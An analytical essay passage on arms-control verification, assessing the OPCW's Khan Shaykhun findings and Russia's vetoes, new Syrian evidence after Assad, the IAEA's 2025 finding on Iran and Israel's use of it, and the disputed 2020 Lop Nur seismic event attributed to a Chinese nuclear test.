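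The chemical analysis was more original. Syria made sarin by mixing an alcohol with a precursor called DF, and the OPCW had kept samples of Syria's DF when it removed the declared stockpile in 2014. A laboratory compared the impurities in five of those samples with the residues from Khan Shaykhun. All of them contained phosphorus hexafluoride, which distillation does not remove. It forms when the manufacturer uses hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas, but not when it uses another common ingredient. Two of the stockpile samples also contained a second impurity, which leaves two further groups of by-products in the finished sarin, both of which the laboratory found at Khan Shaykhun. The panel concluded that the precursor had very likely come from Syria, but acknowledged that this did not identify who had released the sarin, since a thief using Syrian DF would have left the same traces.

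A third argument was weaker than the panel thought. Syria said that sarin remaining in the crater after ten days pointed to a badly planned explosion on the ground. The panel replied that a bomb holding 150 to 250 litres would leave 10 to 15 per cent of its contents in the crater, more than a 25-litre device would leave. That comes to between 15 and 37.5 litres. But a device on the ground leaves a larger share of its contents behind than a bomb does. If more than 60 per cent of the 25 litres had stayed in the crater, the device would have left as much sarin as a 150-litre bomb might.

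The panel also stated its conclusions more firmly than its evidence allowed. The experts had called a bomb the most likely cause of the crater but could not completely rule out a device on the ground. In its final list, the panel wrote that the crater "was caused by the impact of an aerial bomb". The investigators had also found no specific information to confirm or refute that a Syrian Su-22 from Shayrat had attacked the town.

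### Could any evidence have answered the objections?

Russia's and Syria's main objections are easier to judge when set beside the evidence that might have answered them.

| Objection | What the inquiry had | What could have answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody inspected the crater | Photographs, videos and satellite images | An early visit; by October, very little |
| Nobody took samples at Shayrat | A visit to the base, without sampling | A positive sample; a negative one would have meant little |
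| The aircraft was too far away | Flight maps, logbooks and one pilot's account | Complete radar data |
| The bomb fragments had no custody record | Fragments that unidentified people had collected | Nothing, after the event |
| Patients reached hospital before the attack | Records that the inquiry did not follow up | Interviews and original hospital registers |
| Rebels staged the attack | Crater analysis and the match with Syrian DF | Evidence of who had held the sarin |

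The hospital records were the easiest of these problems to investigate, so critics could reasonably ask why the panel had not done so. Of 247 patient records, 57 gave an admission time before the attack. Either bad record-keeping on a chaotic morning or staging could explain this. The panel admitted that it had not investigated the discrepancies and could not say which explanation was right, yet it concluded that they did not call its findings into question.

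The inquiry had better reasons for staying away from the crater than for not taking samples at Shayrat. The Nusrah Front, which the UN lists as a terrorist organisation, controlled the town, and someone had filled the crater with concrete. At Shayrat, the inspectors thought they had little chance of finding traces of a single bomb on a base of ten square kilometres. But sampling would have taken little effort once they were there, and a positive result would have been powerful evidence.

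Russia had a reasonable point about the aircraft. One map showed the plane coming no closer than about five kilometres to Khan Shaykhun, and a pilot who had flown that morning said he had stayed seven to nine kilometres away. A weapons expert told the inquiry that a bomb could still have reached the town, and a simple calculation supports this. A bomb released at 900 kilometres an hour from a height of 4,000 metres falls for about 29 seconds and, ignoring air resistance, travels about seven kilometres forward. But it keeps the aircraft's direction, so the plane would have had to be heading roughly towards the town when it released the bomb, and the inquiry did not show that it was.

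Syria's own account of its flights was no more reliable. In April its government said that the air force had bombed Khan Shaykhun with conventional weapons around noon. An air force representative later told the inquiry that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

### The three vetoes

Most of these objections were therefore reasoned disagreement, meaning that evidence could have answered them, at least at an earlier stage. Russia's votes in the Security Council are harder to explain that way. On 24 October 2017, two days before the panel reported, Russia vetoed a renewal of the inquiry's mandate. It said it wanted to read the report first, which was a fair reason to postpone a vote. It vetoed another renewal on 16 November, after reading the report, and the next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the inquiry by just 30 days.

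A Russian chemist and former UN inspector in Iraq defended the vetoes in the Russian International Affairs Council's *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism. What Stands Behind the Russian “No”?*, attributing them to "deep concern with the quality of the investigation". Russia had proposed its own draft resolution, which would have extended the mandate and required a new on-site investigation of Khan Shaykhun, but only four members voted for it. The draft counts in Russia's favour because it specified the evidence Russia wanted. But the inquiry could not collect that evidence once it had ended, and by vetoing even the short extension, Russia gave up the chance to negotiate for the visits it said were missing.

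In the same report, the inquiry also blamed the Islamic State group for firing mustard agent at the village of Umm Hawsh in September 2016, an attack that Syria had reported to the OPCW. The inquiry had not visited that site either. It relied on a dozen witnesses, the estimated paths of two mortar shells and the group's earlier use of the same agent. Anyone who thought the inquiry could not decide Khan Shaykhun without a visit should have had the same doubt about Umm Hawsh, but Russia directed its objections at Khan Shaykhun.

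The pattern of objections looks more like dismissal than any single objection does. It also delayed the attribution of at least one attack. Human Rights Watch's *Syria*, published in the week of the first veto, urged the Council to keep the inquiry because it had yet to investigate other attacks, including the one at Ltamenah. The inquiry closed before it could take up Ltamenah, and that attack was not attributed until 2020.

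### Acting without the Security Council

The new attribution team was the most productive of the alternatives. By December 2024 it had blamed the Syrian military for the Douma attack and four others, according to the BBC's *'I want justice'*. Because the team answered to the OPCW, no single state could veto its mandate. Russia and Syria then disputed its legality, which evidence about helicopters or chlorine could not settle.

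Governments also imposed their own sanctions. In April 2017 the United States sanctioned 271 employees of the Syrian research centre responsible for chemical weapons, and in 2018 the European Union created a sanctions list for people involved with such weapons anywhere. Prosecutors in several European countries opened cases. French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad in November 2023 over the Ghouta attack, but France's highest court cancelled it in July 2025 because he was a serving head of state when it was issued. He no longer held office by then, so judges could issue a new warrant, but he had fled to Russia.

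It is hard to say how much any of this changed Syria's behaviour. Chemical attacks became rare after 2018, and Nidal Sheikhani, who directs a Syrian centre that documents them, says the last one was in 2019. Fear of exposure or of more American missile strikes may have helped. But by then the government had retaken most of the territory where it had used chlorine, so it had less need of chemical weapons.

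The OPCW's suspension of Syria's voting rights in 2021 had a clearer aim, which was to make Syria declare what it was hiding. Assad's government never did. It had been fighting for survival, and a vote in The Hague mattered very little by comparison. The Executive Council restored the rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'*, 2026). The main change was in government. Disarmament had barely begun, and inspectors had not yet seen any of the newly declared bombs destroyed.

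### What inspectors found after Assad

Syria told the OPCW in 2013 and 2014 that it was declaring its whole chemical arsenal. The secretariat doubted this for years because the declaration had gaps and kept changing. In May 2026 its inspectors, working with the new authorities, found weapons that Syria had never declared. They disclosed the discovery in a monthly update on 26 May, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026).

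In November, Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new Director-General, told member states that the find included 42 aerial bombs, that Syria then declared them, and that the OPCW verified their destruction in August (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). They were the first declared chemical weapons whose destruction in Syria the OPCW had verified since 2014. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) gives the number as "at least 42". In early November inspectors also identified what they believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Later that month Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, again under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

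These discoveries settle one old dispute by showing that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Even one undeclared chemical bomb would have refuted the claim that Syria had declared everything. The bombs alone do not prove that officials hid them on purpose, but that is the much more likely explanation because the government had obstructed investigators for years.

Iraq's account also had gaps, but they did not lead to a hidden stockpile. The gaps justified further inspection in both countries, but no one could tell from them beforehand which country was still hiding usable weapons.

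Syria has also handed over documents. Sheikhani said in October that the OPCW had received about 100,000 of them, covering how the old government made, stored and moved chemical agents and who gave orders to use them, along with lists of witnesses for the attribution team (Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). This is a Syrian claim carried by the state news agency, whose figures need care. Sheikhani counted 3,234 deaths from chemical attacks, but a statement the agency published two months earlier put the total at more than 1,500.

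### New evidence on Douma

The undeclared bombs have some bearing on the sarin attacks, because they weaken any argument that Syria had nothing left to use after 2014. They have almost no bearing on Douma, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical and finding bombs in a depot does not show who dropped two gas cylinders on a city in 2018.

Abdul Rahman Hijazi, who had testified to the Fact-Finding Mission, told the BBC in December 2024 that intelligence officers had detained him, threatened his family and told him to say that dust, not chemicals, had killed people. The mission's 2019 report did mention witnesses who blamed smoke and dust. Hassan Diab was 11 when Russia and Syria presented him in The Hague, three weeks after the attack, among witnesses who said there had been no attack. Now 19, he has given an interview to The Observer. Lucas (2026), in *Now and Then*, reprints the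 opening of that interview and says that Russia had forced the boy to lie. Lucas also wrongly dates the OPCW's attribution to March 2019, when it came in 2023.

These retractions mainly remove evidence against an attack. A frightened witness would have blamed dust whether or not there was gas, so his original account was never strong evidence that dust was the cause. His new account deserves more weight, although he also had incentives to change his story, because his neighbours had shunned him for the old account and he now lives under a government that wants to hear this one.

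Tawfiq Diam, whose wife and four children died, described an explosion, a foul smell and "yellow foam coming out of people's mouths". He had kept silent for six years because he expected prison or worse, according to Michigan Public (2024). His testimony supports the finding that people died from a chemical. But it also confirms a detail that the OPCW has not fully explained, since heavy foaming was one of the symptoms that led the German toxicologists to reject chlorine. He thinks more than 100 people died, while the OPCW counted 43.

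None of these witnesses could have known whose helicopter was overhead, and identifying it was the weakest step in the attribution. The old Syrian government denied to the end that Assad's forces were responsible, but the new one accepts that they were. No new evidence about Douma prompted this change, so although it is a reason to discount the old denial, it does not prove that Assad's forces were responsible.

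The archive could provide more evidence about Douma if it holds flight records from Dumayr airbase or orders to the Tiger Forces. The OPCW has not yet published a reassessment of Douma based on it. Courts will want such records too. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that Syrian prosecutors should not charge any detainee unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence. Investigators will have to check any records they find, because official logs can be incomplete. The logbooks from Shayrat recorded only conventional strikes on the morning of the Khan Shaykhun attack, so a similar entry from Dumayr would do little to clear the Syrian air force. An order to load chlorine cylinders, in a file that the old government never expected outsiders to read, would be much stronger evidence.

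## When a finding becomes a pretext: Iran in 2025 and 2026

Russia and Syria refused to accept what inspectors had found. Iran complains that its enemies were too eager to use a finding. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors declared Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iran early the next morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesman, said Israel had used the IAEA's latest report as a pretext.

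### Four tests for a pretext

Outsiders seldom see a government deciding to act, but four questions can help them to recognise a pretext:

1. Would the government have acted without the finding? Military preparations that began earlier suggest that it would.
2. Does the action fit what the inspectors found? Bombing a factory fits a finding that the factory makes weapons better than a finding that its records are incomplete.
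3. Did the finding change in the retelling? A government that strengthens a finding before citing it probably needed more than the inspectors had given it.
4. Did the accused state have time to put things right? If the bombs fall before it could have complied, compliance was probably not the aim.

Only the question of whether the government would have acted without the finding bears directly on whether the finding was a pretext. The answers to the other questions are circumstantial evidence and can mislead. A government that expects an attack within days can't allow months for a remedy, and politicians also exaggerate findings they sincerely believe, as some probably did before the Iraq war.

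### What the IAEA reported in May 2025

Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it must declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. In November 2024 the Board asked the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment of possible undeclared material. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025).

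Much of the 22-page report concerns old activities at four places, which Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) review in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. The IAEA concluded that Iranians had drilled and processed natural uranium at Lavisan-Shian in 2003 to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. It also concluded that they had carried out explosive tests at Marivan, four of them with full-scale versions of the system that compresses a bomb's core. Varamin had housed a pilot plant for converting uranium. Iran emptied the plant in 2003 and 2004 and later stored equipment from it in containers at a depot in Turquzabad. Iran moved the containers in 2018, and inspectors do not know where the contents are now. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at every site except Lavisan-Shian, which Iran had cleared so thoroughly that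 they could not take useful samples.

The IAEA also could not account for some of the roughly 10 kilograms of uranium metal that Iran had made in secret experiments between 1995 and 2000. This was natural uranium, in which only 0.7 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Even the whole 10 kilograms would contain only about 70 grams of uranium-235, so the missing metal was a sign of concealment rather than a stock of bomb material.

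The IAEA was much less definite about the present. *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, quotes the agency as saying it had "no credible indication of an ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear programme". But the agency could not give an assurance that Iran's programme was entirely peaceful until Iran answered its questions.

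Most governments were worried about the uranium that Iran had declared. In May, Iran held 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent uranium-235, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. Most power reactors need 3.5 to 5 per cent, and weapons need 90 per cent or more. At 60 per cent, most of the enrichment needed for a weapon is already done. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. A plant that keeps all 7 has to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60 per cent, and only 4 more to reach 90 per cent.

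Iran pointed out, correctly, that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60 per cent and that the IAEA was monitoring the stock. Grossi was concerned that no other state without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to that level. He told Fox News that Iran had enough for several warheads, "but this should not be equated with a nuclear weapon" (Owen and Tobin (2025), in *UN nuclear chief says Iran has material to build bombs*).

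### What the Board decided

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution drafted by the United States, Britain, France and Germany, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it and that two members did not vote. The resolution states that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material since 2019 constitute "non-compliance". The Board made that judgement itself, as Grossi's staff had only called some of Iran's behaviour "contrary to its obligations".

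The Board also found that the Agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. This describes a possibility that inspectors could not rule out, as with the weapons unaccounted for in Iraq. It is not a finding that Iran had diverted any material.

The Board asked Iran to explain the particles credibly, say where the missing items were, and provide access. It called these steps urgent but set no deadline, and it put off the report to the Security Council that its Statute requires after such a finding. It also endorsed the ongoing talks between Iran and the United States. The next round was due in Muscat on 15 June, according to IDSA's *The Israel–Iran War and the Nuclear Factor*, a brief from an Indian defence institute.

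### Iran's argument against the IAEA

Iranian officials made their case in pieces, in letters, interviews and posts. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Western governments commissioned the report for political reasons.
2. The IAEA wrote a biased report, using material from Israel.
3. The same governments turned it into a finding of non-compliance.
4. Israel used that finding to justify its attack.
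5. The IAEA therefore shares responsibility for the attack.

The claim about political motives is partly right. The Board had requested the report, and four Western governments sponsored the vote. In her RUSI commentary, Darya Dolzikova accepts that complaints of politicisation at the Board "may technically hold some water". But member states are supposed to make political decisions there, and she points out that the IAEA has had concerns about Iran under several Directors General.

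Iran made the charge of bias on 3 June, before the vote, in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It objected that in December 2015 the Board had closed the file on Iran's past activities. But the IAEA took its samples at Marivan, Varamin and Turquzabad in 2019 and 2020, so the 2015 decision could not have settled what they meant. Iran had a better case over Lavisan-Shian and Marivan, which the Agency no longer listed as outstanding. The Agency included them because the Board had asked about "past and present" issues. According to Albright and colleagues, it stated that "no longer outstanding" did not mean resolved.

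Iran also objected that much of the information came from Israel, a "staunch enemy" that had killed Iranian scientists. That is a good reason to distrust documents and photographs, on which the account of explosive tests at Marivan seems to depend heavily, but not particles that the IAEA's own inspectors collected. Iran's only remaining explanation for the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad was that someone had planted them as sabotage, which would not explain the missing uranium metal. Iran replied that the laboratory's material had been under IAEA seal since 2003, but the experiments had ended by 2000, so the seal could not show what had happened to the metal in between.

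Iran's complaint about procedure deserves more sympathy. Iran said the IAEA published conclusions about the neutron sources and about gas cylinders at Varamin without ever having asked it about them. If so, the Agency gave Iran no chance to answer new accusations before they appeared in a report that was widely expected to lead to a vote.

A more serious distortion occurred between the report and the resolution. The Board recorded that Iran had run an undeclared programme "until the early 2000s", but left out the IAEA's statement that it had no credible indication of an ongoing one. Baghaei accused Grossi of having "obscured this truth" in his report, according to Shafaq News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over “biased” reporting about nuclear program*. That was unfair to Grossi, whose report included the statement, but it would have been a reasonable criticism of the governments that drafted the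 resolution.

### How Israel used the finding

Israel's Foreign Ministry welcomed the vote as "a necessary and overdue step", Shafaq News' *IAEA Resolution* (2025) reported. Five days later the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, defended the attack in a letter to the Security Council, which Israel's ambassador, Danon, circulated as *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025). Sa'ar relied mainly on "reliable intelligence" that Iran had recently sped up secret work on a weapon, but he also wrote, "As recently determined by the IAEA Board of Governors, Iran is in non-compliance". Because Israel cited the finding in defending the attack, some of its defenders are wrong to say that the attack had nothing to do with it.

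Israel made stronger claims than the IAEA had. The Israeli wording on past work and on the uranium comes from a 12 June statement quoted in JNS's *In first since 2005, IAEA declares Iran in nuclear noncompliance*.

| | IAEA report, 31 May | Board resolution, 12 June | Israel, 12 and 17 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past work | Structured programme until the early 2000s | The same | "Systematic clandestine nuclear weapons program", no end date |
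| Undeclared programme now | "No credible indication" | Not mentioned | Speeding up, according to Israeli intelligence |
| Highly enriched uranium | Serious concern | Serious concern | Proof of a non-peaceful purpose |
| Compliance | Some conduct "contrary to its obligations" | Non-compliance | Non-compliance |

Sa'ar reported the compliance judgement itself correctly. The exaggeration lay in what the ministry put around it.

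The attack also poorly matched the finding. The Board had complained that Iran had not answered questions about places it had mostly abandoned twenty years earlier. Israel struck enrichment sites that inspectors were visiting regularly, along with missile bases, commanders and scientists. Attacking these targets could not help explain the particles at Varamin. The strikes make more sense as a response to the uranium stockpile, but the Board did not base its finding of non-compliance on the stockpile.

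Iran had less than a day to respond, and used it badly by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its underground plant at Fordow. Sa'ar cited this too: "Rather than complying with its obligations, Iran responded with a further escalation." His description of the announcement was accurate, but no government could have searched its archives and admitted inspectors overnight. Israel says it faced a "last window of opportunity" and that diplomacy had failed. If its intelligence was right, the lack of time proves little about its motives, but it also means Israel attacked because of that intelligence rather than the Board's finding.

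Nearly all the public evidence suggests that Israel would have attacked even without the IAEA's finding. On the day of the vote, Axios' *Iran vows new nuclear steps in response to IAEA censure* (2025) reported that Israel was preparing for possible strikes and that the United States had moved some staff out of the region. A campaign of that size takes longer than a night to plan. Israel had also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, both times years before the IAEA's Board found the country non-compliant.

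Israel's defenders cite the earlier planning to rebut Iran's charge that the report triggered the war. But evidence that Israel had already decided to attack strengthens the charge that the report was a pretext, because a pretext by definition does not cause the action. Iranian officials have weakened their case by making both accusations at once. The vote could still have affected the timing by making an attack easier to defend abroad, but no one has produced evidence that it did. The US State Department denied any connection, according to JNS's *US says IAEA censure of Iran not tied to Israeli offensive*.

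Another common reply, which is correct, is that Israel did not rest its legal case on the finding. In a paper in the legal journal JUSTICE (2026), Israel's Foreign Ministry argues that the two countries were already at war, so Israel needed no new justification, and that in any case it was defending itself against an imminent attack. The US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025) also invokes collective self-defence for the American strikes.

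But lawyers had little choice, because the UN Charter permits force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), which explains this rule, interprets self-defence narrowly, as a response to an actual attack, and concludes that both countries' strikes were illegal. Israel interprets it more broadly. On either interpretation, a breach of an inspection agreement is not a ground for war, so the finding could not have justified the strikes legally. Its use was political, to show other governments that the IAEA's members also distrusted Iran.

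The finding was therefore a pretext, though a minor one. Israel cited it to justify an attack it had almost certainly chosen on other grounds, but it stated those grounds openly, and the finding takes up one sentence of Sa'ar's letter. Inspectors' figures played a much larger part in the public argument before the Iraq war.

### Was the IAEA responsible?

Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, held Grossi and the IAEA "fully responsible for this sordid state of affairs". Mohammad Javad Zarif, a former foreign minister, accused Grossi of "complicity". Israel's use of the finding doesn't support either charge. Misuse doesn't make an accurate report inaccurate, and the Agency would have failed in its duty if it had hidden unanswered questions for fear of the consequences.

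Grossi tried to limit the misuse. On 17 June he told CNN that the IAEA had not had "any proof of a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon" (*IAEA Chief Says There’s ‘No Proof’ Iran Working Toward a Nuclear Bomb*). Two days later he told the same network that the report "could hardly be a basis for military action", as quoted in News Sniffer's *UN watchdog report ‘hardly’ justification for attack on Iran*. He added that military action was a political decision that had "nothing to do with what we are saying".

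Even this statement became stronger as news outlets repeated it. In Ynet News' *IAEA chief, after Iran threat*, he says that the findings "cannot serve" as a basis for military action, and in Okaz he says that the evidence "cannot be used as a pretext". He also stopped short of clearing Iran. In TASS's *IAEA experts saw no signs of creating nuclear weapons by Iran*, he said at the end of June that inspectors had seen no weapons programme but that Iran was "not answering very, very important questions".

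His clarification came four days after the first bombs fell, and the American strikes still followed. An earlier clarification might not have changed anything, because the preparations were so far along, but it would have made the finding harder to cite.

### What the attacks did to inspection

Inspectors in Iran were losing access well before June 2025. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, Iran gradually stopped observing its limits. According to IDSA, it ended the IAEA's extra inspection rights in February 2021 and removed surveillance equipment in June 2022. But inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants and could measure the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent to a tenth of a kilogram.

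Inspectors have not been able to check that stock since. On 13 June Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. Satellite images from 19 and 20 June showed a queue of lorries outside Fordow, and several analysts inferred that Iran was moving uranium before the American bombers came. On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until Iran received assurances about the safety of its sites and scientists. The law did not make clear who should give them. Iraq had similarly shut inspectors out after the air strikes of December 1998.

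The IAEA last estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. That is about 44 kilograms per bomb. If inspectors returned and found nine-tenths of the stock, the missing tenth could still make a bomb, so regaining partial access would not remove the worry.

Inspectors lost access because of Board votes as well as bombing. Iran had negotiated a procedure with the IAEA for resuming inspections at the damaged sites, but formally cancelled it when the Board passed another critical resolution in November 2025 (Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran chose this response, and the Board maintains that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. But after the bombing, Pezeshkian asked the French president, Emmanuel Macron, what Iran would gain by letting inspectors in, and Dolzikova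 calls the question "entirely reasonable". The attacked plants had been under IAEA inspection, and she fears that other states will conclude that openness helps an enemy choose targets.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Washington described the strikes to the Security Council as "necessary and proportionate" self-defence (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*). Israel's representative told the Council that Iran had fortified its nuclear facilities instead of allowing inspections, according to a United Nations summary. By then the lack of inspections was partly a result of the first attack. A government can thus bomb a site, lose track of what is inside, and later cite that uncertainty as one reason to bomb again. Iran could have broken this sequence by admitting inspectors, and Israel and the United States by not attacking.

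### The report to the Security Council

On 10 June 2026 the Board voted by 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to press Iran for an inventory of its nuclear material and access to verify it. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the Board recalled its finding of non-compliance and regretted that Iran had done nothing to remedy the breach. It had made that finding a year earlier, the day before the attacks began. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) wrongly dates the finding to the 2026 meeting, which would place it after the attacks.

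On 9 September the Board finally asked Grossi to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Baghaei replied that Iran had committed no breach and that the so-called non-compliance "stems from" the American and Israeli attacks, in the words of Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot have caused the original finding, which came before them, but his claim is at least half true of the year without access to the bombed sites.

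The four Western sponsors ignored that half. Wells Griffith, the American ambassador to the IAEA, said on their behalf that it was "imperative that we hold Iran to account" and that safeguards obligations "are not optional". One of the four governments was at war with Iran and had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that week, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

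Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. The legal objection is weak, because the IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds. If anything, the Board reported late. The matter was also never purely technical, since the Statute leaves it to governments to decide whether a state has kept its obligations. Russia and China can each veto new measures in the Security Council, so the report is unlikely to lead to any. The UN's older sanctions on Iran had already come back into force in 2025.

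Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible". That may be true of some collapsed tunnels, but the Board had also asked for a written account of where the uranium was, which Iran could supply without sending anyone underground. Two weeks later Pezeshkian told Fox News that Iran was "willing to submit ourselves to verification", provided it was part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

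## Sensor alarms too weak to settle the question

IAEA inspectors had visited Iran's enrichment plants and measured most of the uranium that worried governments, but no international inspector has been to Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in Xinjiang, to find out whether China tested a weapon there on 22 June 2020. The public evidence is mainly a faint tremor that a station in Kazakhstan recorded. The United States says a nuclear explosion caused the tremor, China denies this, and the organisation that runs the sensors cannot tell who is right.

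### The accusation

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a "yield-producing nuclear test", Michigan Public reported. He said China had hidden it by *decoupling*, setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. The State Department had voiced concern about Lop Nur in 2019, but its April 2025 compliance report did not mention such testing, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

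Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, replied the same day that the monitoring system "did not detect any event consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said this "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026).

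On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the event had taken place at 9:18 Greenwich time with a magnitude of 2.75, and that the station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres away, had recorded it. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Floyd then said in a second statement that the system had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart at that minute, but that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from this data alone (CTBTO, 2026). Two days later NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, wrote that it had also found a small signal but "cannot confirm or refute the allegation".

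### Detecting a tremor and identifying its cause

Floyd's two statements look contradictory, and *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) finds it unclear why the CTBTO took eleven days to mention the two events. Much of the difference is in the wording. *Detection* means noticing ground movement above the usual background, while *identification* means working out what caused it. Floyd first said only that the system had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test, so it could still have recorded something too faint to classify. Analysts also had no publicly stated time to check until Yeaw gave one.

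But Floyd had added to the confusion. On 6 February he said that the system could *detect* nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and on 17 February that it could *identify* them. "Identify" is the accurate word, since the network had just reported far smaller events. Six days later, in a speech to the Geneva conference, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (Floyd, 2026), he said that the system registers "extremely small events" but cannot determine the origin of everything it detects.

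Seismologists identify explosions partly by comparing compressional and shear waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves. At Makanchi the compressional waves were stronger, as expected for an explosion. However, an earthquake sends out its waves unevenly, and a station in the wrong direction can miss most of the shear waves. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so it could still have been natural.

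More stations would help, because an explosion should produce similar signals in all directions. In February 2022, stations as far away as Alaska recorded a magnitude 4.8 event close to Lop Nur. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared its waves with older records and found that they resembled earlier earthquakes in the region more than past nuclear tests. Signals were weaker at stations in China, Europe and Australia, probably because the source had radiated unevenly. The 2020 event was too small for that kind of comparison.

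Proof of an explosion would not prove a nuclear test either. The treaty bans any nuclear explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but allows chemical explosions and *subcritical* experiments, which don't start a self-sustaining reaction. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) quotes Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, who thought a few tonnes of chemical explosive could have produced the tremor. He said nothing published about the signal showed that it must have come from an explosion, a nuclear source, or even the test site.

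His last point is stronger than it may seem. The CTBTO's two positions are about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than a hundred kilometres from the test site. If both positions rest on Makanchi alone, these distances do not mean much. A station estimates direction from the order in which a wave reaches its separate instruments, and at a distance of 720 kilometres, an error of five degrees moves the estimated source by about 63 kilometres. The events could therefore have happened in one place, possibly the test site, but the data do not show this.

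### The size of a muffled explosion

To compare the tremor with the 500-tonne threshold, seismologists have to convert its magnitude into an explosive yield. One formula, fitted to Soviet tests in hard rock in Kazakhstan, is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

where *Y* is the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT. It puts an unmuffled explosion of 500 tonnes at about magnitude 4.2, and one of magnitude 2.75 at about 5 tonnes. The formula comes from much larger explosions, and an error of a quarter of a magnitude unit would roughly double or halve the result. NORSAR's estimate was 3 to 15 tonnes, and Dando spoke of perhaps tens of tons. The State Department's was 10 tonnes, according to Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*. The hundred tons that Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* attributes to the US government is well outside this range.

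These are the yields of explosions packed tightly in rock. In a large cavity the pressure falls before it reaches the walls, so the rock flexes instead of shattering and the seismic waves are weaker. How much weaker depends on the rock and on the cavity's shape. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report that gives a record reduction of 70 times, in a salt dome, and estimates 20 to 40 times for other rock. Kitov (2026) reports in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities achieved reductions of only about 5 to 10 times.

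| Where the device explodes | Reduction | A 300-tonne explosion looks like | A signal that looks like 10 tonnes could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in rock | None | 300 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
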